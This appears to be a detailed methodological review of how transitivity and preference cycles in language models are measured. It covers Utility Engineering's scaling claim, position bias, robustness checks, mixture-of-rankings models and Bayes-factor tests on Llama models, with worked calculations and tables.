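Mazeika and colleagues write that cycles become rarer with "model scale", but their plot uses MMLU accuracy, which measures capability rather than size. Many of the models come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have not published their models' sizes.

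Among the 18 open models in the comparison chart, capability mostly rises with size. The chart lists the models in order of MMLU accuracy, and the rank correlation between this order and their sizes is about 0.89. The main exceptions are the two Llama 2 models, which are older. Llama 2 13B ranks below Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has about a ninth as many parameters. Without the Llama 2 models, the correlation is 0.98. A plot against size would therefore probably show a similar decline in cycles, and the open models provide little evidence about whether size or capability explains it.

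Mazeika and colleagues do not report cycle rates for individual models or label the points in their plot, but those rates could help separate the effects of size and capability. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B are the same size, but the newer model has higher MMLU accuracy. If it also has fewer cycles, size cannot be the reason. If Llama 2 13B has more cycles than Qwen2.5 1.5B, capability predicts transitivity better than size does. The Qwen2.5 family, with seven models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, would show most clearly how cycle rates vary with size. MMLU accuracy rises with every step in size, so comparing these models can't separate size from capability, but it would show whether the trend holds within one developer's models of the same generation.

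Another drawback of using MMLU accuracy to measure capability here is that both it and the preferences come from multiple-choice questions. A model that has trouble connecting an option's content with its letter will get a low MMLU score, and its preferences will also look random. Part of the correlation could therefore reflect this shared format rather than values. Wang and colleagues, who found the same trend in 20 models in 2026, used a broader index of capability because many of their models were near the top of the MMLU scale.

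When models come from different developers, the more capable ones don't always produce fewer cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which presents a data set of human preferences between long answers to questions, also tested language models as judges of the answers. GPT-4o produced cycles in 4.7% of cases, while the newer Llama-4 did so in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%. Judging answers is a different task from choosing between outcomes, and three models are too few to establish a trend, but the result suggests that training and task can matter more than general capability.

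### How much decisiveness alone could explain

Average confidence rose with MMLU accuracy, so some of the decline in cycles could come from growing decisiveness alone. A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much.

Suppose that every model has a ranking and follows a Thurstonian model in which all options have the same variance and their means lie along a bell curve. Spreading the means further apart makes the model more decisive but leaves the ranking unchanged. If c is the model's average confidence over random pairs, the expected cycle rate among single answers is

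cycle rate = 1/4 − (3 / 2π) × arcsin( ½ sin²( π(c − ½) ) ),

with angles in radians. This follows from the standard formula for the probability that three correlated, normally distributed quantities are all positive. Here, the quantities are the differences in momentary score that decide the three choices. The same method gives an approximate rate of majority cycles over 20 answers, with ties broken at random.

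| Average confidence | Cycles, single answers | Majority cycles, 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 60% | 23% | 11% |
| 70% | 17% | 4% |
| 80% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 0.7% | 0.06% |

For GPT-4o's average confidence of 90.3%, the formula predicts a cycle rate of 2.45%, which matches the reported logarithm of −1.61. The match is this close partly by luck, because the assumptions are rough. For example, using 20 answers slightly exaggerates a model's confidence, and correcting for this raises the prediction to about 2.6%. But if the researchers calculated cycles from the probabilities of single answers, GPT-4o has about as many cycles as we would expect from a chooser with one ranking and the same level of confidence.

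If GPT-4o's 2.5% rate counts majority cycles, it is more than ten times the rate of about 0.2% expected from a chooser with one ranking and GPT-4o's decisiveness. Some of GPT-4o's usual choices would then be truly cyclic, unless the excess came from ties or from the selection of close pairs. It is unclear from the published description whether the rate counts majority cycles.

Greater decisiveness alone could produce a decline as steep as the reported one, even if the weakest model had as clear a ranking as the strongest. In the plot, average confidence runs from about 60% to nearly 100%. When cycles are counted from single answers, going from 60% to 94% would lower the cycle rate from 23% to 1%, which is almost the full range of the cycle plot. When they are counted from majority answers, this explanation works less well for the weakest models. A model with a ranking and a true average confidence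 of 60% should then have a cycle rate near 11%, so a rate close to 25% would suggest that it has no ranking or that its confidence is barely above 50%.

Utility fit depends on decisiveness as well as transitivity, so a better fit does not by itself show that cycles are rarer. Suppose we knew the exact ranking of each chooser in the table and used it to predict the majority of 20 answers. We would be right about 77% of the time for a chooser with 60% average confidence, 88% at 70%, and 97% at 90%. Accuracy would therefore rise with capability even if the models' rankings were equally clear. GPT-4o's accuracy was 92.0%, about five points lower than this calculation predicts. The gap may come from errors in the fitted utilities or from choices that don't follow a single ranking.

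The 92.0% accuracy also gives a rough check on the number of majority cycles. If the 8% of wrong predictions were true departures from a ranking, spread evenly over all pairs, about 7.4% of triads would be majority cycles. The reported figure is much lower, at 2.5%. If that figure does refer to majority cycles, GPT-4o's departures must be mostly between outcomes close in rank, where reversing a choice turns few triads into cycles.

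Other results in the paper suggest that decisiveness doesn't fully explain why cycles become rarer. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple formulas for predicting an outcome's utility from the model's internal activations. The probes predicted small models' choices hardly better than chance, but they predicted larger models' choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. If a small model had a clear ranking and merely followed it inconsistently, a probe should do noticeably better than chance. However, a ranking could exist in a form that a linear probe can't detect, and the chart of these results includes only three models, with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

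The researchers also found that models' utilities become more similar as MMLU accuracy rises. Each outcome appeared in about 36 comparisons on average, with 20 answers per comparison, so the fit should recover a ranking even from fairly indecisive answers. If weak models had the same ranking as strong ones and were only less decisive, their fitted utilities should also have been similar. But a weak model could still have a clear ranking that differs from those of other models.

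The study therefore shows most firmly that its most capable models choose almost as if they were following a ranking. It is less certain that weaker models lack one. The researchers' data could test this better, because 20 answers per pair are enough to calculate both kinds of cycle rate. If weak models still had many more majority cycles than their decisiveness predicts, growing decisiveness alone would not explain the decline in cycles.

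### Robustness checks

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether superficial changes to the questions affect a model's utilities. They used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and varied the following:

- **Language:** They asked the questions in English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish.
- **Syntax:** They changed capitalization, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors.
- **Framing:** They reworded the question, for example from "Which option do you prefer?" to "Which of these choices would you select?"
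- **Labels:** They replaced A and B with other pairs, such as Red and Blue, 1 and 2, or X and Y.
- **Context:** They placed the question after long records of unrelated software engineering work.

They fitted a new set of utilities for each variation and report that all the sets correlated highly with one another, and much less with randomly generated utilities. In a separate test, they followed seven outcomes through ten stages of a software engineering record and found that the outcomes' utilities changed little. They also varied the sampling temperature, which left the mean utilities almost unchanged (correlations above 0.99), and the number of answers per question, which had a somewhat larger effect on GPT-4o.

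These are good reasons to think the two models' broad rankings don't depend on the exact wording, but they provide much less evidence about cycles. A fitted utility function can't contain a cycle, so fitting removes what the cycle rate measures. Most cycles also involve outcomes that are close in rank, and reversing a choice between two such outcomes hardly changes the correlation between two lists of 500 utilities. A change in wording could therefore double the cycle rate and still leave the correlation very high.

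Temperature shows the problem most clearly. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model chooses like the decisive chooser described earlier, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.99 and a cycle rate of 1.8%. Raising the temperature to 2 halves the log odds of each choice, so the probabilities become 0.75, 0.75 and about 0.91. The cycle rate rises to 10.8%, although the ranking is still A, B, C and the relative distances between the options, measured in log odds, are the same. The two sets of utilities would be perfectly correlated, so their correlation would not reveal the sixfold increase in cycles.

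The checks also cover only two models, both fairly capable. To find out whether the decline depends on the prompt, researchers would have to recalculate cycle rates for weak and strong models in each format. The weak models matter most because a different format might reveal rankings that the A/B prompt hides, which would make the decline much smaller.

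## The dispute over models that keep choosing the same position

If a model answers "A" to every question, whatever the options are, its cycle rate depends entirely on which option the experimenter labels "A" in each question.

| Arrangement | Result for each pair | Cycle rate |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs follow the order of one list | The option earlier in the list wins | 0% |
| Each pair gets a random order | A coin toss decides the winner | 25% on average |
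| Each pair appears in both orders, pooled | Every pair ties | 0% if only strict cycles count, 25% if researchers break ties at random |

A careless ordering of the options could produce a violation rate of 100%. If the experimenter shows A before B, B before C, and C before A, a model that always chooses the same position will give answers that form a cycle.

Few models are this extreme, but many behave this way on some pairs. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines 27 runs of an experiment on whether models favour model-written text. Across the runs, position decided between 8% and 84% of the items, with a median of 40%. Mazeika and colleagues assume that a tie on such a pair means the model is indifferent, but critics have questioned this.

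### The objection and the reply

In online discussions of the February 2025 version of *Utility Engineering*, one reader pointed to a thread on X showing several cases in which the order of the options influenced a model's answer more than their content did. The reader accepted that pooling the two orders controls for this effect, but saw the effect as a sign that the preferences are weak and that the study might not measure what it is meant to.

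Another reader reran the released code with GPT-4o-mini. Given a choice between saving one person from a terminal illness (option A) and receiving $30 (option B), the model chose the money 68% of the time. With the options swapped, it chose to save the person 99.999% of the time, so it leaned towards "B" in both orders. The 68% figure is doubtful because Mazeika could not reproduce it and the reader's own results varied widely in later runs.

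Mazeika and colleagues replied in an appendix. They argue that a model with no preference still has to give some answer, and that always choosing the same letter is its way of expressing indifference. People in forced-choice experiments may do the same. On this view, order averaging is right to record a tie. They offer three pieces of evidence:

- **Fit:** Across many models, fitted utilities predicted held-out choices much better when the researchers averaged over both orders.
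- **A worked example:** GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. When they raised the sum to $10,000 or lowered it to $1,000, it chose the same option in both orders.
- **Direction:** When a model had no clear preference, it usually favoured the same letter. GPT-4o tended towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B".

The reader who had rerun the code found the argument about indifference sensible, while maintaining other objections to the study.

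### A rival account with a constant position bias

The same behaviour could arise in a model that does have a preference. Suppose position simply adds a constant to the log odds of the Bradley–Terry model:

log[ P(first option) / P(second option) ] = d + b.

Here d is the difference between the two options' scores, and b is the position bias, which is positive if the model favours the option listed first. Swapping the options reverses the sign of d but leaves b unchanged. Whenever b is larger than the size of d, the model favours whichever option is listed first, even though it prefers one option to the other.

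*DIAL* (2026) uses this formula to correct for position bias in models that judge other models' answers, and traces the formula to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver. Each judge has its own value of b. If the formula holds, showing even one pair in both orders is enough to separate b from the scores.

In the GPT-4o-mini example, the two reported probabilities would give a bias of 6.1 towards the second option and a preference of 5.4 for saving the person. Without the bias, the model would choose to save the person 99.5% of the time. Pooling the two orders gives only 66%, which looks like a weak preference.

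This additive model explains GPT-4o's choices about the car equally well. At $1,000 and $10,000, the difference in value outweighs the position bias, but at $3,000 it doesn't. A constant b would also produce a consistent lean towards one letter.

The improvement in fit does not show which account is correct either. Suppose position decides 40% of pairs and content decides the rest. If each pair appears once in a random order, someone who knows the model's exact ranking can predict 80% of its answers, namely all those that depend on content and half of the others. If the researchers pool both orders, the additive model implies that the preferred option wins slightly more than half the time on every pair, so the ranking would predict every majority given enough answers. Under the indifference account, the pairs that position decides become ties, and any gain in accuracy would have to come from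 a better-fitted ranking or from how the researchers scored ties.

In the additive model, position bias can also create cycles in a chooser with a fixed ranking. Suppose A, B and C are evenly spaced, with d = 2 between neighbours and d = 4 between A and C. The table shows what happens as b grows when the experimenter asks about each pair once in a random order.

| Position bias b | A over B, both orders pooled | A over C, both orders pooled | Cycle rate |
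|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 98% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 74% | 94% | 9.6% |
| 4 | 56% | 75% | 22% |
| 6 | 51% | 56% | 25% |

Mazeika and colleagues report that order effects become rarer in larger models. If b shrinks relative to d as models grow, the cycle rate among single answers will fall, even if small and large models have the same ranking and equally strong preferences.

Majority cycles would be much less common, because collecting ten answers in each order largely cancels the bias. With b = 4, A would win the majority against B 71% of the time, tie 28% and lose less than 1%. But under the indifference account, those ties would count as a lack of preference, even though the model would choose A 88% of the time if position had no effect.

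### What would separate the two accounts

The clearest test would compare the log odds of choosing the first-listed option in each order. Half their sum gives the position bias, and half their difference gives the preference. The additive model predicts that the bias is the same for every pair, and that even "always A" pairs show small preferences consistent with the language model's overall ranking. If "always A" means indifference, those pairs should show no preference, and the bias should be strong for them and weak for other pairs.

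Another test is to improve one option slightly. If GPT-4o valued $3,000 exactly as much as the car, it should choose $3,100 over the car in both orders. The additive model instead predicts "always A" for a range of sums. Mazeika and colleagues describe only three sums, so the width of this range is unknown. A wide range would also be a problem for the indifference account. If the car tied with both $3,000 and $3,100, but GPT-4o preferred $3,100 to $3,000, its indifference would not be transitive, as in the example of the cups of coffee.

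Researchers could also add a "no preference" option. If the indifference account is right, models should choose it for the pairs where they otherwise always answer "A".

### Hidden preferences in *Fragile Preferences*

*Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) tested whether order effects only break ties or override real preferences in GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, and repeated part of the experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet. The models chose wall colours for a child's room and job candidates from their résumés. The models had to answer with the name of the colour or candidate, so a bias toward the letter "A" could not affect the results.

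The researchers sorted the options into four quality levels and compared options within each level. To check the levels, they confirmed that models usually chose options from a higher level over options from the level below. They asked about each pair of colours 50 times in each order at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. The résumé test covered four professions, with 768 comparisons per model at each temperature. The table shows how often models chose the first option at a temperature of 1. Without position bias, every figure would be close to 50%.

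| Model and task | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, colours | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, colours | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B, colours | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, colours | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, résumés | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, résumés | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, résumés | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |

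Every model favoured the first option when both were good and the second when both were bad. A constant b can't explain this reversal. A simple version of the indifference account can't explain it either, because a model that used "the first one" to mean "equal" should do so for bad options as well. Yin and colleagues suggest that models might compare each option with a reference point learned in training, but they note that this does not clearly explain why some models favour the middle option of three.

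To find out whether a preference lies behind an order effect, they classify pairs by comparing answers at two temperatures:

- **Robust preference:** At a temperature of 0, the model chooses the same option in both orders, and at 1 it still chooses that option more than half the time.
- **Fragile preference:** At 0, the model chooses the same position in both orders, but at 1 it chooses one option more than half the time.
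- **Indifference:** At 0, the model chooses the same position in both orders, and at 1 it chooses each option half the time.

Their example uses a version of the additive model in which one option has a utility of 5, the other has 5.1, and whichever is listed first gets a boost of 0.2. Without randomness, the option listed first always wins. If random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction is added to that option's utility, the option with the higher utility wins 62.5% of the time, averaged over the two orders. In this case, raising the temperature reveals a preference that can't be seen in deterministic answers.

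At a temperature of 0 in the experiment, position determined at least 98% of the colour choices. The researchers then collected 600 answers per pair at a temperature of 1 and found a statistically significant preference in 8 of 12 colour pairs and 5 of 12 résumé pairs. If the models had been indifferent in all 24 cases, about one significant result would be expected by chance.

Most of these preferences were weak, but a few were substantial. Claude 3 Haiku chose Pale Linen over Oyster 64% of the time, yet at a temperature of 0 it nearly always took the second colour, even when that was Oyster. Combining the 64% with the model's position bias suggests that it chose Pale Linen about 34% of the time when that colour came first and 94% when it came second. Under the additive model, its preference for Pale Linen would be about 74% without position bias. Llama 3 8B preferred one of two mediocre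 résumés 66% of the time. "Worse" here means worse by the model's own choices, since the experiment has no independent measure of which colour or résumé is better.

This is good evidence that a model can have a preference even when it always chooses the same position. How often this happens is less clear, because Yin and colleagues deliberately picked colours that were close in quality and whose order affected the choice. The models may have been indifferent in the 11 pairs without a significant result.

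### Is the bias stronger when options are equal?

The investment experiments in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* come closest to testing the additive model directly. Seven open models chose between portfolios with different returns and risks, and the researchers recorded the logits behind each answer. They showed each pair in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position twice. This never happened when one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of cases when the higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% when the model's estimated utilities for the two portfolios were equal.

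Both accounts predict this pattern, but the study also lets us compare bias when the portfolios differ with bias when they are identical. When they are identical, d is zero, so any lean towards one label must be bias. The study reports a score for this lean, which converts into log odds. The table compares those log odds with the average bias, ignoring direction, estimated from choices between different portfolios.

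| Model | Bias, different portfolios | Bias, identical portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.4 | 7.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.3 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.6 | more than 10 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.4 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.6 | 1.9 |

In the first four models, the bias was more than five times as strong for identical portfolios as for different ones. A habit of choosing one label when the options are equal can produce this difference, but a constant b can't. A constant b fits Gemma 2 and the smaller Llama model better. Biases in opposite directions can cancel out in the averages for different portfolios. Qwen 3 8B, for example, favoured the first option in one set of portfolios and the second in another. Even there, its bias was only about 1.0.

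However, identical portfolios are easy to recognize as equal. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 14B had the strongest position biases on identical portfolios, but they chose by position in only 36% and 39% of cases when different portfolios had equal estimated utilities. If they usually responded to indifference by choosing a fixed label, these figures should be much higher, unless the utility estimates were too rough to produce truly equal pairs. The habit may therefore apply to obvious ties but not explain choices such as the one between $3,000 and a car.

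Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested what happens when a model can express indifference. They asked GPT-4o to compare the value of human lives from the 11 countries used in *Utility Engineering*. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose the middle for every pair. On a four-point scale without a middle, it favoured some countries over others.

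This result supports the idea that forced choice can make an apparently neutral model look partial. But it doesn't fit the claim that models express indifference by always choosing one position. Khan and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders, so always choosing the same position would have averaged out and left the countries equal. GPT-4o may have had weak preferences that the neutral option concealed, or it may have been trained to call all lives equal when it can. A similar test on less sensitive choices, such as money and cars, would be more informative.

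### Wording, labels and cycle rates

Position bias also depends on how researchers phrase the question. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) compares 50 ways of asking a model to choose between names, cities or numbers. A wording that favoured the first option for names usually did so for cities too. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), changing the labels or the order of the answers affected measured values more than rewording the question did. That study measured agreement with statements, so it does not show how these changes would affect cycle rates.

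Asking models to reason first can strengthen the bias. In the investment experiments, it grew in all four models tested this way, from 0.2 to 2.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. This might partly explain why Liu and colleagues found more cycles when models reasoned before answering.

Researchers have tried several ways to handle these effects. Wasson and colleagues varied the order but did not fully explore prompt design. Chawla and colleagues asked about each pair with four wordings, both orders and randomized labels, and still found violations of strong stochastic transitivity. Pooling wordings prevents any one of them from determining the result, but it can mix different rankings if a model's ranking depends on the wording. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) instead uses variants of each prompt to identify and remove inconsistent comparisons.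 This makes rankings of models more reliable, but a cycle rate calculated after the filtering would understate how often cycles occur.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* again provides the most direct evidence on wording and transitivity. It repeated its test with a more compact prompt and with one that used neutral synonyms. The table shows the share of two-step chains (A preferred to B, and B to C) in which the model did not prefer A to C. Random choices would give 50%.

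| Model | Original wording | Compact | Neutral synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.7% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.3% | 6.0% | 9.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.6% | 10.7% | 5.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.4% | 4.9% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 3.7% | 1.7% |

All the models' failure rates stayed far below chance, so none of the wordings destroyed their rankings. But wording changed the failure rate by as much as ten percentage points, more than most of the differences between models. Position bias does not consistently explain these changes. In Gemma 2, failures became more common as the bias on identical portfolios grew, but in Ministral 3 they were most common with the wording that produced the least bias.

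Wording also affected comparisons between model sizes. Qwen 3 14B had fewer failures than Qwen 3 8B with all three prompts. Llama 3.1 70B did better than Llama 3.1 8B with two prompts and worse with the compact one. Judging from the percentages, each figure is based on only about 100 to 160 chains, so a gap of one percentage point is one or two chains.

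## Statistical tests of transitivity on Llama 2 and Llama 3

The studies described so far count cycles, subsets with a cycle, or chains that fail to close. Some psychologists who study human choice object that such counts do not test transitivity, because random variation can both create cycles and hide them. They instead work out what transitivity implies for choice probabilities, then test whether the recorded answers are compatible with those implications.

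Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) applied this approach to ten Llama models in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, which appeared in the same month as *Utility Engineering*. They found few violations at any size, which seems hard to reconcile with a decline from frequent cycles to rare ones.

### Gambles designed to produce cycles

The approach grew out of a dispute about human choices. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to make people choose intransitively among five gambles, which ran from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 (gamble A) to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00 (gamble E). With each step from A to E, the chance rose by 1/24 and the prize fell by 25 cents. Each gamble was on a card that showed the prize as a number but the chance only as a black sector on a disc, so people could compare prizes more easily than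 chances. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when two gambles were neighbours and the better chance when they were far apart. Anyone who did this would prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, but E to A, which is a cycle.

Tversky screened 18 Harvard students for signs of intransitive preferences, kept eight, and asked each about every pair of options 20 times over five weeks. One student chose A over B 75% of the time, B over C 85%, C over D 80% and D over E 85%, but A over E only 15%. He concluded that five of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity. As Regenwetter and colleagues recount, Iverson and Falmagne corrected his statistics in 1985 and found that only one of the violations was statistically significant.

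### Three rankings that add up to a cycle

Regenwetter and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how switching among rankings can produce a majority cycle. An adviser meets a student three times a week and always picks the venue closest to where she is teaching that day. From nearest to farthest, the venues are A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays.

Every choice she makes follows a ranking. A is closer than B on Mondays and Fridays, B is closer than C on Mondays and Wednesdays, and C is closer than A on Wednesdays and Fridays. So over the term she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with days in place of voters.

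The mixture model of transitive preferences generalizes the example. For each question, the chooser draws a ranking at random from some fixed distribution and answers according to it. P(xy) is then the total probability of all the rankings that place x above y. The model allows any distribution over rankings, but it still limits the choice probabilities. For any three options,

P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1.

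Every ranking with x above y and y above z also has x above z, so P(xz) must be at least as large as the probability of drawing such a ranking. That probability is at least P(xy) + P(yz) − 1, so P(xz) must be too. With up to five options, any set of forced-choice probabilities that meets this condition for every triad can come from a mixture of rankings, but further conditions apply when there are more options.

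The adviser's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is exactly the limit. Regenwetter et al. compare her with a colleague who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. His choices give 1.1, so no mixture of rankings can produce them, even though they look more orderly than hers. A mixture could produce his choices only if he picked A over C at least 80% of the time.

Neither hypothesis implies the other:

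| P(AB) | P(BC) | P(AC) | Weak stochastic transitivity | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | holds | holds |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | fails | holds |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | fails | holds |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | holds | fails |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | holds | fails |

The number of cycles in the adviser's answers depends on how often her ranking changes. If she answers all three questions on the same day, her answers never form a cycle. If each question comes on a random day, they form a cycle a third of the time, which is more often than if she answered by tossing a coin. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) focuses on the assumption that people draw a new preference for each choice, and contrasts it with another way of analysing the data.

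### What the human data show

When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data, six of the eight students had choice frequencies outside the limits of the mixture model, but the deviation was statistically significant for only one of them. Chance variation in 20 answers per pair could account for the results of the student with the 15% figure (p = 0.34).

They then ran their own experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of five gambles. Two of the 54 resulting data sets significantly violated the mixture model, both from the same person. The test was reasonably sensitive, since in simulations it rejected the model for 77% of 1,000 randomly chosen sets of probabilities that violate it.

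The number of cycles poorly predicted these results. Each data set contains 200 triads of single answers, because five gambles make ten triads and the students answered every pair 20 times. The two data sets with significant violations contained 29 and 46 cycles. Another student's answers formed 49 cycles, a rate of 24.5%, but fitted the mixture model perfectly.

Researchers still disagree about Tversky's result. *Risky decision making* (2016) notes that several later studies did not reproduce his pattern, and that a mixture of transitive preferences could have generated his data. Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* and concluded that many people violate weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. Their model of these choices builds on Tversky's idea that people compare gambles one feature at a time. The two positions are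 partly compatible, because a mixture of rankings can also violate weak stochastic transitivity. Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman compared rival explanations for such violations in *Violations of transitive preference* (2024).

### The same gambles for Llama

Song and colleagues tested Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion. They tested each size in a base version, trained only to continue text, and a version that Meta fine-tuned to hold conversations and follow instructions, called "Chat" in Llama 2 and "Instruct" in Llama 3. They gave the models three sets of gambles from Tversky and two from a 2014 study by Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober. Each set has five gambles, which make ten pairs.

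Each prompt described two gambles, such as a 29.17% chance of $25.43 and a 33.33% chance of $24.16, and asked the model which it would choose. Six formats combined two ways of writing the chance (a fraction or a percentage) with three ways of writing the prize (a bare number, with a dollar sign, or with the word "dollars"). Every pair appeared in both orders with ten random seeds. With five sets of 20 ordered pairs each, the ten models gave 60,000 answers in total.

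Some base models did not answer properly at first. Llama 3 8B, for instance, wrote "I choose Gamble 1. I choose Gamble 2. I choose neither." The researchers therefore ended the prompt with "I choose Gamble" and let every model add one token.

They analysed each combination of model, gamble set and format separately, giving 300 cases. In each case they pooled the two orders, so there were 20 answers per pair, as in Tversky's experiment.

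These 20 answers may not be as independent as a person's. The researchers reset the seed before every question and reused the same ten seeds. If the seed alone determines the random draw, a model with no preference and no position bias will choose the same position in both orders under a given seed, and so pick each option once. Its answers will then split exactly 10–10 on every pair, whereas independent answers would vary around that split, so accidental violations would be rarer. The published list of ten seeds also contains one seed twice.

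The paper's description of Tversky's second set also differs from the original. It lists the last two gambles' chances of winning as 10/24 and 11/24, but Tversky used 14/24 and 16/24. If the models saw the gambles as printed, some of the choices were easy, because the last two gambles have both a lower chance of winning and a smaller prize than the middle one.

### How the Bayes factors work

A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Song and colleagues compared each version of transitivity with an unconstrained hypothesis that allows any choice probabilities. They counted a Bayes factor above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity, one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive.

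The usual way to calculate such Bayes factors starts by treating all combinations of the ten choice probabilities as equally likely. About 12% of these combinations satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, and 5% satisfy the mixture model. (The 12% is the rounded 11.7% chance that random choices among five items contain no cycle in Liu and colleagues' test.) The language model's answers then make some combinations more likely and others less likely. The Bayes factor is the share of the total probability that satisfies the hypothesis after this update, divided by the share before it.

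The stricter hypothesis can therefore have a higher Bayes factor. If the answers leave no doubt that both hypotheses hold, the Bayes factor is 1/0.117, or about 8.5, for weak stochastic transitivity and 1/0.05, or 20, for the mixture model.

If a model always picks the option in the same position, each pair splits 10–10 once the researchers pool the orders. This split gives no evidence about which option in a pair wins more often, so the Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity is exactly 1. But it is strong evidence that all the probabilities are near 50%, well within the range the mixture model allows, so that model's Bayes factor is about 19.

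The other chooser always follows one ranking, so each pair splits 20–0. Weak stochastic transitivity scores nearly the maximum of 8.5. The mixture model scores lower because it sets tighter limits on the choice rates, and 20 answers per pair are too few to confirm that these are met. For example, if A beats B and B beats C 99% of the time, A must beat C at least 98% of the time. The mixture model scores highest for a chooser that ignores the gambles.

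Pooling the orders contributes to this. If a model always picks the first option, its answers follow the ranking ABCDE in one order and EDCBA in the other, and the pooled answers are an equal mixture of the two. Wasson and colleagues, a later team that includes all three researchers from the Llama study, point out that the average of several sets of choice probabilities can fit the mixture model even when the separate sets do not. If the separate sets all fit, their average does too.

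### Eleven failures in 600 tests

Song and colleagues tested both hypotheses in each of the 300 cases and found substantial evidence against transitivity in 11 of the 600 tests. Ten of these failures concerned the mixture model. The other concerned weak stochastic transitivity, in a case where the mixture model also failed.

All 11 came from fine-tuned models, and Llama 3 8B Instruct alone accounted for seven. The other four fine-tuned models shared the remaining four, while the five base models had none. The failures were also unevenly spread over the formats:

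| Chance of winning shown as | Bare number | "Dollars" | Dollar sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Percentage | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Each cell covers 100 tests, so the failure rate was 6% for percentages with dollar signs and 1% for the other formats combined. There were few failures and most came from one model, so this is weak evidence that the format matters in general. The gamble set with the most failures (four) was the only one in which expected winnings fall steadily as the chance of winning rises.

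Song and colleagues also recorded which hypothesis had the higher Bayes factor in each case. It was usually the mixture model, and consistently so for base models. The results for fine-tuned models were less consistent, especially among the larger ones and in Llama 3. Weak stochastic transitivity was favored overall only for Llama 3 70B Instruct.

The two extreme choosers suggest an explanation. If base models mostly answered by position or at random, the mixture model would greatly outperform weak stochastic transitivity. As models became more decisive, that gap would narrow and eventually reverse. This is a conjecture, because the published results do not include each model's choice frequencies, but it agrees with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that more capable models are more decisive.

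Song and colleagues cannot conclusively explain the failures, but they suspect fine-tuning. Meta trained the Chat models to prioritize helpfulness and safety and the Instruct models to follow directions, which may have made their answers more variable. But if "more variable" means closer to 50–50, fine-tuning should make the mixture model easier to satisfy. A clear failure requires fairly decisive answers, such as always choosing A over B and B over C but splitting evenly between A and C. A language model would fail in this way if it chose the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles but chose between distant ones by their position in the prompt.

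They also warn that limiting answers to one token may matter, because models often solve problems more accurately when they reason first. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models which reason before answering complied better with four axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, across several model families and sizes. Liu and colleagues saw the opposite when models compared summaries, documents and story events. The type of question may explain the difference. By default, Tak and colleagues' reasoning models tended to maximize expected winnings. A model that works out the expected value of each of Tversky's gambles can rank them by it, but has no similar calculation for ranking summaries.

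### Does this contradict a decline with scale?

A model can pass this test with a high cycle rate, so the Llama results are not clear evidence against the rate falling with scale, even though the 7-billion-parameter models passed. A model that chose at random would satisfy both hypotheses, although a quarter of its triads would be cycles. The small models that produced many cycles in *Utility Engineering* could therefore have passed too if their answers were close to random. The cycle rate of the Llama models may also have fallen steeply with size without changing any of the test results.

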